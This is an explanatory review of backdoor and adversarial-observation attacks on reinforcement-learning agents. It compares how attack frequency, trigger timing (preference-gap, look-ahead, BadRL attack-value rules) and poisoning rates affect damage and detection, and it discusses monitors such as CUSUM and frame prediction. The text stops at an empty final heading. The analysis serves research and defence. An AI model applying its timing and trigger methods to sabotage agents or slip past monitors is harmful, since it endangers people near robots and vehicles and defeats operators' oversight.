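# Occasional trigger attacks on deployed reinforcement-learning agents: how attack frequency affects damage and detection

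## What the attacker can change and what a monitor can see

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image), takes an action and gets a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Through trial and error, it learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. These agents play video games and steer robots.

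A trained agent acts on the observations it receives, so someone who can alter them may be able to make it act badly. Most of the first experiments, in 2017, altered every observation. An attacker who alters only a few has less control over the agent but gives a monitor (any program or person that watches the agent for signs of tampering) less to notice.

### A driving agent as a Markov decision process

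Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the trained rule that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which is one run of the task. Many papers discount later rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, with γ a little below 1.

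An imaginary driving agent receives one camera image at each time step and steers left, steers right, goes straight or brakes. It earns a reward of 1 for every step in its lane. A drive lasts 1,000 steps unless a crash ends it early, so a perfect drive has a return of 1,000. Altering an image does not change the state, which includes the actual positions of the road, the barrier and the other cars, so it does harm only through the action that the policy takes in response.

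The harm from a wrong action depends on the action value Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose 800 steps remain and the road is straight and empty. Going straight has a Q of 800. Steering left for one step has a Q of perhaps 799, because the policy corrects the error on the next image. If there is a concrete barrier on the left, going straight still has a Q of 800, but steering left has a Q of 0 because the crash ends the drive. Steering left therefore loses about one step of reward on the empty road but 800 beside the barrier, which makes the stretch beside the barrier a critical state.

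*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports a case from the video game Pong in which one altered frame made the policy miss the ball and lose the point. Several wrong actions together can also do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Three consecutive steps of steering left can take a car off an empty road, although any one of them alone would do almost no harm.

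### Two kinds of attack and the access they need

An adversarial perturbation is a small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input that can sharply change its output. It works against an ordinary policy that nobody has tampered with. The attacker computes the change for the current image and adds it before the policy processes the image. On four Atari games, Huang, Papernot and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in many cases this cut the agent's return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has only 256 levels of brightness, so a change that small would be lost in rounding. An attacker who relies on it has to alter the numbers that enter the policy directly, because an object held in front of the camera could not produce it.

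Before deployment, this attacker needs knowledge but no access to the training. In the white-box case, he has the policy's weights. In the black-box case, he trains a substitute policy on the same task, computes the perturbation against it, and relies on the same perturbation to mislead the target. In the 2017 experiments, these transferred perturbations were weaker but still did significant damage in most games. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the same two cases. The requirements have loosened since 2017. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) starts from recordings of somebody performing the task safely, which need not come from the target policy.

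The attacker has to do more after deployment. In that robot study, the attacker still reads the current observation at every control step, searches for a perturbation and adds it to what the policy receives. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), states the general assumption that the attacker can reach the observation channel directly or infer what passes through it.

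An attacker who backdoors a policy does most of the work during training, making the policy behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in its observation and then take a bad action. According to *PNAct* (2025), a user can get such a policy by paying someone else to train it or by downloading it ready-made from a third party. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes that the attacker has broken into the training machine and can change the recorded observations and rewards. The attacker in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) needs less access. They publish a doctored simulator in which other people train their agents, and never read or change a reward.

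Once the policy is deployed, the attacker only has to make the trigger appear, which requires no computation at that point and no knowledge of the policy's current input. The attacker can alter the data between sensor and policy, as with a perturbation, or place the trigger in the environment. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) draws this distinction, which matters for defending a robot because encrypting the camera's data connection does not block a trigger such as a sticker on the floor.

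Two teams have shown the effect on small wheeled robots. In the simulator study, a robot that normally waits for another vehicle at an intersection accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) laid a printed patch on the floor along the robot's route. Their attacker controlled part of the camera image but not the laser range-finder readings, which the policy also used. The robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials with the patch, compared with 21.3% to 57.0% for three earlier backdoor methods on the same robot. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

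High success rates in simulation therefore do not necessarily carry over to hardware, and Huang, Ye and colleagues note that researchers had studied these backdoors almost exclusively in simulation. Both teams' results show that a backdoor can survive the move to a physical robot. Because the teams attacked policies they had trained themselves, the results do not measure how often anyone has planted a backdoor in a product.

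### Attack rate, budget and burst

The attack rate, or attack frequency, is the share of an agent's time steps on which the attacker alters the observation. The attack budget is the maximum number of steps the attacker will alter. A burst is a run of consecutive altered steps. With a budget of 20 in the 1,000-step drive, the attack rate cannot exceed 2%. The attacker can alter every fiftieth image, 20 images in a single burst, or 20 images one at a time beside barriers. The rate is 2% in each case, but the damage and the evidence left behind may be very different.

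Papers measure attack frequency in different ways. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, use an "attack ratio", the probability of an attack at each time step, which equals the attack rate on average but not in every episode. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, a survey of the security of reinforcement-learning agents, mention a cap of one altered frame per fixed number of frames. Such a cap rules out bursts, which a plain budget permits. They also use "budget" for the number of pixels that may change in one frame, and many papers use the word only for the size of the perturbation. An attack with a tiny budget in this last sense may still alter every observation.

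The poisoning rate is the share of *training* steps that the attacker corrupts to plant a backdoor. It was 5% in the floor-patch study and less than 0.05% in *SleeperNets*. It does not measure how often the trigger appears after deployment.

In the physical world, the attacker may not be able to choose single steps. The robot with the floor patch had a camera that took 22 to 24 images a second, so a patch that stays in view for two seconds appears in more than 40 images. The timing and length of the burst then depend on the robot's speed and the patch's position.

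### False alarms, delay and evidence

A monitor has no advance information about whether or when an attack will start. It can fail by raising an alarm when no attack is under way (a false alarm) or by raising a true alarm late. The detection delay is the number of time steps between the start of the attack and the alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive shortens this delay but causes more false alarms, and it is easy to underestimate how many. If the driving agent receives ten images a second and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the car has a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

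Suppose a casino uses a fair coin, and a cheat may at some unknown moment swap it for one that lands heads 60% of the time. No single toss reveals the swap, but each is weak evidence for or against it. The usual score for a toss is the natural logarithm of the result's probability with the cheat's coin divided by its probability with the fair coin. Heads scores ln(0.6/0.5), or +0.182, and tails scores ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.223. After the swap, the average score per toss is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020.

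That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the cheat's coin from the fair one. It measures how easily samples from one probability distribution can be told from samples of another. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.368, about eighteen times as much. If it is zero, the two coins behave identically, and *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) points out that no test then does better than guessing. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence of the fair coin from the 90% coin is 0.511. Papers differ in which order they use, so their numbers are not always comparable.

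The information rate of an attack is the average evidence of the attack that a monitor gets from each time step. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) uses this rate to put a lower limit on the detection delay for a given tolerance of false alarms.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, turns such scores into an alarm. It keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long quiet period can't build up a large negative total that would hide a later attack. While the coin is fair, the average score is slightly below zero, so the total keeps falling back. After the swap, the total tends to climb, and CUSUM raises the alarm when it passes a threshold. If each coin's tosses are scored using that coin's odds, the total takes on the order of 200 tosses to reach a threshold of 4.6 with the 60% coin and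 about 10 to 12 with the 90% coin. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait for detection.

The test can score observations only if their probabilities under attack are known. A monitor that has never encountered the attack lacks these probabilities and must use a guess or a learned anomaly score instead. Even a quick alarm may be of little use, because a delay of one step is too long when the agent is beside a concrete barrier.

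### Four things a monitor might notice

A monitor that catches the altered observation can act before the policy does. One approach compares each image with a stock of clean ones and removes whatever does not fit. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested a published defence of this type on the game Breakout. It removed a white square in the corner of the screen but missed a trigger that consisted of a missing tile in the wall of bricks. They also tried monitoring the activations inside the policy's network. In a small grid game, simple classifiers trained only on clean episodes flagged up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with 3% false positives. This method requires access to the network, which not every defender has. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a recent runtime monitor, assumes the defender cannot inspect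 the policy's parameters.

Odd actions are hard to identify because they depend on the situation. Braking is normal for a car, but odd on an empty motorway. Many policies also choose actions partly at random, and Behzadan and Munir observe that an action caused by an attacker can therefore look like an ordinary random choice.

Lin, Liu and colleagues dealt with this by predicting the current image from earlier images and actions, running the policy on both the real and the predicted image, and comparing the action probabilities. A large gap counts as an attack. On five Atari games their method did better than detectors that examine one image at a time, and the gap stayed visible during bursts of 200 attacked frames. The setting favoured the monitor, though, because their attacker did not know about the defence and, in the main test, attacked half of all time steps, which is rather far from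 an occasional attack.

Sometimes every image and action is ordinary and only the sequence is improbable, as when a lorry is 40 metres ahead in one image, absent from the next, and back in the one after. Russo and Proutiere argue that keeping each alteration small does not make an attack stealthy, because a size limit does not account for how the process moves from one step to the next. A rule like CUSUM can accumulate this sort of evidence over steps that are individually unremarkable.

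The fall in return is the weakest signal for preventing damage because in many tasks reward comes rarely or late. A chess program may receive none until the game is over, and the driving agent's reward does not clearly drop until it crashes. Franzmeyer and colleagues also consider agents that compute their own reward from what they observe, so altered observations can distort the reward too.

### Triggers that could occur by themselves

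Ashcraft and Karra formally distinguish two kinds of trigger. A simple trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment cannot produce, such as a greyed-out corner of the screen in the game Boxing. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce.

In the grid game LavaWorld, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the trigger is made of the game's own lava squares. In some episodes, a short extra line of these squares forms a cross or a T with the main river of lava. The backdoored policy walks into the lava when this shape comes into view. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern, and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

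The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers is less clear in practice. Vyas and colleagues call their missing tile in-distribution because it looks like something that could appear in Breakout, but they note that the game's mechanics never produce it. It would therefore fall outside Ω under Ashcraft and Karra's definition. The experiment shows that a particular defence can still treat a trigger as clean even if it is impossible in the game.

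Formal work on backdoors often assumes, as both *SleeperNets* and the simulator study do, that triggered observations never occur normally. The proofs in *SleeperNets* need this assumption because the attacker rewards one action in triggered states while the original task may reward another, and the two rules would conflict if a triggered state could also occur normally. Rathbun and colleagues add that the attack can still work in practice when the assumption fails, if triggered states are rare enough during normal training.

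If a trigger pattern has probability zero in normal operation, an ideal monitor with an exact list of the observations possible in normal operation would detect the attack at the first trigger, however low the attack rate. The KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the normal one is then infinite. Real monitors have no such list, which is why triggers of this kind get past them. Russo and Proutiere avoid the problem by considering only attacks whose effects could also have arisen without an attack. Under that condition, evidence builds up gradually, and it makes sense to ask how many times an attacker can intervene before being detected.

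A trigger inside Ω also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it can appear by chance. If the LavaWorld cross appeared randomly in one episode in 10,000, a developer who tested the policy on 1,000 random episodes would have about a 10% chance of seeing it before deployment. After deployment, the policy would still fail in about one episode in 10,000 without an attacker.

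## Attacking only some time steps: the Atari experiments of 2017 and their successors

In February 2017, Huang and colleagues published an attack that altered every frame of a game. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called this the "uniform attack" and thought it crude. In Pong, misleading the policy just before the ball reaches the paddle loses the point, but doing so while the ball is far away changes nothing. They also expected that altering every observation would make detection more likely. Over the next four years, several teams tried to find out how few steps an attacker needs to alter, mostly in Atari games and with attackers who knew the policy's weights.

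### The optimisation problem

Take an episode of L steps. Let s_t be the observation at step t and δ_t the perturbation available for it. A binary variable b_t is 1 if the attacker uses the perturbation and 0 if he doesn't, so the policy receives

s̄_t = s_t + b_t δ_t.

The attacker chooses every b_t and δ_t to make the expected return as low as possible, subject to

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L ≤ Γ.

Γ is the attack budget, which Lin, Hong and colleagues assume to be far smaller than L.

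An episode of L steps allows 2^L patterns of attack. Even if the attacker alters exactly 20 images in a 1,000-step drive, he can choose the steps in about 3 × 10^41 ways, and he would have to find the best perturbations for each. He also cannot score the steps separately and add up the results. An altered observation changes the action, which changes the next state and every observation after it, so the value of attacking step 500 depends on what he did at step 100. Lin, Hong and colleagues therefore used a rule that considers one step at a time instead of seeking an exact solution.

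### A threshold on the action-preference gap

The rule infers the importance of a state from the policy's own output. If a well-trained policy gives all actions similar probabilities, the choice probably matters little. If it strongly prefers one action, a different one is probably costly. The action-preference gap is

c(s) = max_a π(s, a) − min_a π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The attacker alters the observation whenever c(s) is at least β, a threshold fixed in advance. He then looks for a small perturbation that makes the policy choose the action it liked least.

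Suppose the imaginary driving agent has a barrier on its left. It goes straight with probability 0.90, steers right with 0.06, brakes with 0.03 and steers left with 0.01. The gap is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, which exceeds the threshold β = 0.8, so the attacker alters the image to try to make the agent steer left. On an empty stretch of road, the policy might give 0.40 to going straight, 0.25 to steering to each side and 0.10 to braking. The gap is then 0.30, so the attacker leaves the image alone.

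Raising the threshold β lowers the attack rate, but the number of altered steps still depends on how the episode goes and can exceed the cap Γ.

The rule also needs action probabilities, which some policies do not produce. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value, Q, for each action and takes the action with the highest value. Lin, Hong and colleagues turned these values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each action a share proportional to e^(Q/T), and set T to 1. With two actions, Q-values of 800 and 790 give a probability gap of 0.9999, and Q-values of 800 and 0 give a gap of 1.0000, so the threshold can hardly distinguish a mistake that loses 10 units of return from one that loses 800.

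### The same damage with a quarter of the steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues tested the rule on Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each game they attacked policies trained with DQN and with A3C, an algorithm whose policies output action probabilities directly. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels in an ordinary image. They varied β to find the lowest attack rate that reduced the return as much as the uniform attack did, which averaged 25% of the time steps. The DQN policies were more vulnerable than the A3C policies in every game except Pong.

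A rate of 25% is still high, since it means 250 altered images in the 1,000-step drive. But that rate did as much damage as attacking every step, and an attacker who only wants to lower the agent's score somewhat could attack less often. The experiment also didn't compare the rule with attacking a randomly chosen quarter of the steps, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in attacked steps came from the rule.

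Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, came closer to such a comparison. They attacked an A3C policy that played Pong, using perturbations of size 0.001. One version altered every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, and did rather little damage. The other altered a frame only when the policy's value function, its estimate of future return, was above a threshold. This version altered about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective. Because the budgets were nearly equal, the difference must come from the timing. However, the evidence covers only one game and one training algorithm.

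Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a fresh perturbation for every frame. Reuse saves the attacker most of the computation, but the attack rate stays at 100%. The number of perturbations computed can therefore be much lower than the number of altered observations available to a monitor.

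Later experiments used other timing rules, such as the return that a wrong action would cost or the entropy of the action probabilities.

### Looking several steps ahead

The preference gap does not account for anything after the current step. Lin, Hong and colleagues also tested a tactic that planned ahead. They trained a model to predict future frames and used it to plan a series of wrong actions leading to a chosen state. When that state was fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

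Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction to decide when to attack. At each step, their "critical point attack" predicts where the agent will be a few steps later if nobody interferes, then predicts the outcome of each possible short sequence of wrong actions. If one of these sequences would take the agent far enough from its normal course, the attacker attacks. The attacker has to define "far enough" for each task, and for a car Sun and colleagues used the distance from the centre of the road.

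In the driving simulator TORCS, altering a single observation usually caused a collision or loss of control. In Pong and Breakout, the attack needed two altered observations. Sun and colleagues also trained an attacking agent, the antagonist, to learn when to attack. Its reward was the negative of the victim's reward, so it did not need a hand-written measure of danger. It needed three steps in the two Atari games. On four simulated robots, it needed one step for Hopper, two for Inverted Pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah, so the abstract's figure of "fewer than 5" for the robots is slightly wrong.

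The comparison with earlier work needs more correction. Sun and colleagues set their one or two steps against the 25% in the 2017 paper, but when they ran the preference-gap rule themselves, it needed far less than 25%:

| Task | Preference-gap rule | Critical point attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 steps (9.0%) | 2 steps |
| Breakout | 5 steps (4.5%) | 2 steps |
| TORCS | about 80 steps (20%) | 1 step |

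In Pong, the attack therefore improves from six steps to two. Judging by the percentages, these counts seem not to cover a whole game. Six steps are 9.0% of about 67 steps, whereas Kos and Song's 125 evenly spaced injections imply an episode of roughly 1,250 frames. Sun and colleagues say that the antagonist needed its three steps "in one life cycle", so the Atari figures probably refer to losing a single point or life. If the attacker needs two steps for every point in Pong, making the agent lose all 21 takes 42 steps, which is still only about 3% of a 1,250-frame game. Against the car, the attacker needs to succeed only once, because a crash ends the drive.

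The TORCS results also showed that a large preference gap does not always mark a critical state. In one drive, the gap was large on a straight stretch between steps 65 and 95, but the look-ahead attack targeted the approach to a corner, between steps 105 and 135, where the car was less stable. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy had strong preferences on the straight because it could earn more reward there, although a mistake was not dangerous.

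These low counts depend on a well-equipped attacker, who had the policy's weights and a prediction model trained on about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, that model read the game's memory instead of the screen. The attacker also computed perturbations with a slow, iterative method. Sun and colleagues point out that five steps of a simulated robot last only 20 milliseconds, but the simulator pauses while the attacker computes. A real robot would not pause, and Lin, Liu and colleagues had warned in 2017 that iterative methods may be too slow to attack robots in real time.

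### Why a good moment may not be enough

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that timing rules can miss the worst case however well the attacker tunes them. In their analysis, the attacker chooses at each step only whether to apply a given perturbation method. That method uses the policy's output in the current state and ignores where the resulting action leads.

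They prove that in some Markov decision processes no choice of steps to attack can then produce the lowest possible return. In their example, an agent moves through a grid in which one final square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The perturbation method can divert the agent from the +1 square, but only in a direction that never reaches the −1 square. The return therefore cannot fall below 0, although a different wrong turn would have reduced it to −1. Something similar could happen to the driving agent if its least preferred action were an emergency stop on an empty road, while a gentle turn into a side street led to a cliff thirty steps later.

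The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in games or robot tasks. The classification behind it is also a bit rough, because Qiaoben and colleagues count the 2017 preference-gap attack as "untargeted", meaning that it accepts any wrong action, although it aims at the least preferred one. Their objection still applies, since that action also comes from the policy's output in a single state. It applies less well to Sun and colleagues' look-ahead attack, which simulates consequences, though only for two or three steps. *Deep-attack over the deep reinforcement learning* makes the same objection, that threshold rules ignore the long-term effect of an attack.

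Qiaoben and colleagues propose first training a second policy to get the lowest return it can, then perturbing the victim's observations so that the victim imitates this policy. A DQN policy that scored 9,402 in Qbert without an attack scored 157.5 under the best of the older methods they tried and 13.8 under theirs. However, they altered every observation and tested no timed attacks. Their results show that the choice of wrong action matters a lot, but they do not show how few steps an attacker would need to alter when making a better choice.

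### Random noise as the baseline

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. Their attacker had no access to the agent, its training method or its training environment. The attacker recorded 500 episodes of the agent's play, trained a network to predict the agent's next actions, and computed perturbations against that network. They tested the attack on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Space Invaders and Pong.

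Zhao and colleagues compared these perturbations with random Gaussian noise of the same size. In Cartpole, the crafted perturbations changed the agent's action more often than the noise did, but in all three games the noise lowered the score about as much. This is possible because many of the changed actions did not lower the score. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had a serious flaw in their method and should have used random jamming as the baseline.

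The criticism is fair for attackers who have to work through a substitute network, but it goes too far as a verdict on all the earlier work. Kos and Song did compare the two, with full knowledge of the policy's weights, and found that noise had to be much stronger to do similar damage. Noise up to 0.02 hardly affected their Pong policy, whereas crafted perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. Qiaoben and colleagues also included random noise, and its effect varied greatly:

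| Policy and game | No attack | Random noise | Strongest crafted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| A2C, BeamRider | 15,222 | 14,939 | 188 |
| DQN, BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 6.6 |
| DQN, Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 0.0 |

A2C is a close relative of A3C. Noise had no effect on one of these policies and cut the scores of two others by more than half. Because the effect varies this much, experimenters have to measure it on each policy they attack rather than assume its size.

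An experiment on attack rate therefore needs a run with random noise of the same size, on the same number of steps, at every rate it tests. Without one, a fall in return may only show that the policy copes badly with any disturbance. To measure the benefit of timing, the experiment also needs a run with crafted perturbations at random steps. With a budget of 20 images in the 1,000-step drive, that makes four runs: crafted perturbations and noise, each at steps the attacker chooses and at random steps. None of these early studies included all four. For a backdoored policy, a reasonable counterpart to noise is a pattern of the same size that the policy has not learned to respond to.

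### Detection: assumed in most papers, measured in one

None of the timing experiments included a monitor. Lin, Hong and colleagues reasoned that altering fewer frames would make an attack harder to detect. Sun and colleagues wrote that an agent could easily detect and correct crafted inputs if there were too many of them, but the agents in their experiments could do neither. Kos and Song claimed only that an attack is easier to carry out if it needs fewer injections.

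Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, repeated this assumption. They proposed measuring stealth by the share of actions that stay the same under attack, arguing that a bystander can judge an agent only by what it does. In their tests they altered every frame, and in Space Invaders one version of their attack left 32.59% of the actions unchanged. This measure adds little for occasional attacks. Someone who alters 2% of the observations leaves at least 98% of the actions as the policy would have chosen them, so the score mostly restates the attack rate. A swerve into a barrier also lowers the score no more than a small correction on an empty road, though a bystander is more likely to notice the swerve.

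Of these early papers, only the one by Lin, Liu and colleagues measured detection. Their frame-prediction monitor appeared a few months after the timing paper, which had the same first author. They reported the monitor's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks it catches) only at an attack rate of 50%. In another test, they varied the rate from 0 to 100%, but there they measured the return of an agent that acted on the predicted frame after each alarm. The agent kept much of its performance even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames.

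Results at a 50% attack rate do not carry over to rare attacks. If a monitor flags 90% of altered images and 1% of clean ones, about 99% of its alarms are correct when half the images are altered, but only about 65% are correct at an attack rate of 2%, and 15% at 0.2%. The monitor catches the same share of altered images in all three cases, but an operator who gets mostly false alarms may stop reacting to its alarms.

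Altering fewer steps also gives this monitor fewer chances to detect the attack. If it catches each altered image with probability 0.9, independently of the others, an attacker who alters six images escapes notice about once in a million attempts. An attacker who alters two images escapes once in a hundred attempts, and one who alters a single image escapes once in ten. To that extent the 2017 assumption was right, but this monitor would still catch nine out of ten one-step attacks.

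An attacker who knows about the monitor may have to attack more than one step, and so alter more frames than the damage itself requires. The frame predictor works from several earlier frames, and Lin, Liu and colleagues point out that fooling both it and the policy might require altering frames before the critical moment. They did not test this.

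## Triggers at high-value states: the BadRL experiment

The early timing experiments used policies without backdoors. If a policy has a backdoor, the attacker only has to decide when to show the trigger. In *TrojDRL* (2019), one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues switched the trigger on at a random moment and left it on until the agent failed.

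The trigger was a three-by-three patch of grey pixels in the corner of an Atari screen. During training, the attackers added it to 20,000 of 80 million observations (0.025%) and changed the rewards so that the policy learned to respond with one fixed action, the target action. The finished policies took this action on 99% to 100% of triggered steps and otherwise played normally. In Breakout, they lost a life after an average of 24 triggered steps. A normally trained policy lasted 723 steps with the same patch on the screen, so the patch itself did no harm.

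In Breakout, the ball takes about 20 steps to return to the paddle after each hit. The backdoored policy therefore lost the ball within roughly one round trip. Many of the 24 triggers were probably unnecessary, because a misplaced paddle does no harm until the ball comes down.

In the 2020 version of *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues showed that timing also matters during training. They managed to plant the backdoor when they spread the 20,000 poisoned observations evenly across training, but failed when they put them all at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. They fixed the schedule in advance and left schedules that react to the agent for future work.

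### The attack value of a state

In 2024, Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, proposed choosing the steps by their consequences, both in training and after deployment. They define the attack value of a state s as

V_A(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†),

where π*(s) is the best action, a† is the target action, and Q* is the return the agent can expect if it takes the given action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The attack value is thus the return that the agent loses by taking the target action once.

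Suppose the target action for the imaginary driving agent is steering left, and 800 steps remain. Going straight is the best action in all three of these states:

| State | Q* of going straight | Q* of steering left | Attack value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 800 | 799 | 1 |
| Barrier on the left | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Barrier on the right | 800 | 798 | 2 |

The attacker shows the trigger only beside the left-hand barrier. The 2017 preference-gap rule might also select the right-hand barrier, where the policy strongly prefers not to steer right. A trigger there would not help the attacker, because this backdoor can only make the car steer left. The attack value also measures losses directly, without the distortion from the softmax function.

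The attacker considers only states in which a good policy would take one particular action. In the Breakout example, that action is moving right, and the target action is staying still. The attacker records the attack values of these states and shows the trigger only when the current value is in the top k% of those recorded so far, up to a fixed limit on the number of attacked steps. If the ball is still far away, the paddle has time to make up for one step of standing still, so the attack value is low and the attacker waits.

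Q* assumes the best possible play after one wrong action, so the score doesn't capture damage that builds up over several wrong actions. For example, the agent could drift off the empty road in steps that each have an attack value of about 1.

The attacker also needs a simulator of the task in which he can practise without limit to estimate Q*. Cui and colleagues still call their attack black-box because he need not know the victim's learning algorithm. Rathbun and colleagues object that he is unlikely to have such a simulator if the victim trains on a proprietary task. After deployment, he has to track the agent's state at each step to know when the attack value is high. He could avoid this tracking by using a sticker on the floor as the trigger, but then he couldn't limit the trigger to a single step.

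### Four measures, four games

Cui and colleagues report four percentages for each attack:

- Clean data accuracy is the backdoored policy's return without triggers, divided by the return of a normally trained policy.
- The attack effectiveness rate is the share of the normal policy's return that the backdoored policy loses when the attacker shows triggers.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered steps on which the policy takes the target action.
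- Attack sparsity is the share of all steps, up to the end of the game, on which the trigger appears. It is the same thing as the attack rate, so a *lower* sparsity means a sparser attack.

The results are averages over 150 games for each entry, from five training runs:

| Game | Attack | Return kept without triggers | Return lost with triggers | Target action taken | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
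| Pong | BadRL | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 4.69% |
| Pong | TrojDRL | 98.66% | 87.75% | 99.40% | 12.47% |
| Breakout | BadRL | 100.00% | 84.90% | 100.00% | 0.47% |
| Breakout | TrojDRL | 94.86% | 3.13% | 26.78% | 1.04% |
| Qbert | BadRL | 93.91% | 75.88% | 100.00% | 0.99% |
| Qbert | TrojDRL | 78.04% | 5.35% | 35.29% | 2.02% |
| Space Invaders | BadRL | 99.19% | 76.13% | 100.00% | 4.90% |
| Space Invaders | TrojDRL | 95.49% | 32.63% | 15.93% | 8.62% |

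In a 1,000-step drive, BadRL would alter from about 5 images at the Breakout rate to 49 at the Space Invaders rate. The Pong rate is fairly close to that of Sun and colleagues' look-ahead attack, which attacks two steps per point, or about 3% of a game.

One pair of numbers in the table looks wrong. In Qbert, the policy with TrojDRL's backdoor kept 78.04% of the normal return without triggers but lost only 5.35% with them, which would mean that it played better under attack. Either the second figure was calculated from a different baseline than the one in the definition, or results vary enough between runs to produce this difference.

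### Better timing or a better backdoor?

Timing may not explain why the table shows far more damage from a few well-timed triggers than from twice as many badly timed ones in Breakout and Space Invaders, because TrojDRL's backdoor had hardly taken hold in these two games. A trigger that the policy ignores does little harm at any moment. In Breakout, the policy with TrojDRL's backdoor took the target action on only 26.78% of triggered steps, and choosing at random among the game's four actions would give 25%. In Space Invaders, which has six actions, the figure was 15.93%, which is also about what chance would give.

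Multiplying the attack rate by the success rate gives a rough estimate of the share of steps on which a trigger coincided with the target action. By this estimate, TrojDRL produced fewer of the intended wrong actions than BadRL in three of the four games, even though it used more triggers. The shares were 0.28% for TrojDRL and 0.47% for BadRL in Breakout, 0.71% and 0.99% in Qbert, and 1.4% and 4.9% in Space Invaders.

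The likely reason is the small amount of poisoning. Both attacks poisoned the same share of training steps, 0.003% in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in the other two games. That is between an eighth and a twelfth of the 0.025% that Kiourti and colleagues used to get their 99% to 100%. Equal poisoning is a fair test of which backdoor is easier to plant, but it provides little evidence about when to show a trigger after deployment.

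An independent rerun supports this reading. Rathbun and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a different learning algorithm, and tested weakened versions of both attacks. TrojDRL, without control over the agent's actions during training, reached a success rate of 99.8% in Breakout and 98.4% in Qbert. BadRL, with a hand-made trigger instead of a tuned one, reached 99.3% and 47.2%. They put the trigger on every observation of an episode, including many that BadRL would never have poisoned during training, which may partly explain BadRL's low rate in Qbert. The rerun provides no evidence about timing, but it shows that TrojDRL can plant a working backdoor in both games.

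Cui and colleagues write that BadRL makes 50% fewer attacks than TrojDRL, but the test also largely fixed that ratio in advance. TrojDRL's trigger stayed on until it had covered twice as many states as BadRL's, or until the game was lost.

In Breakout, this limit alone may have kept the damage small. The player has five lives, and the untriggered policies in the TrojDRL experiments went more than 600 steps, on average, from a random moment to the loss of a life. At that pace a game takes about 3,000 steps, and 1.04% of those is 31 steps. TrojDRL needs 24 consecutive triggers to take one life, so even a perfectly planted backdoor might have made the agent lose little more than one of its five lives. The estimate is rough because the two teams trained different policies.

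Pong provides the best evidence that timing matters, because both backdoors worked almost every time in that game. BadRL removed all of the return at an attack frequency of 4.69%, while TrojDRL removed 87.75% at 12.47%. BadRL's advantage is considerable, though much smaller than in Breakout. The two policies also differed in their triggers and training, so timing may not explain the whole advantage.

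### The missing ablation

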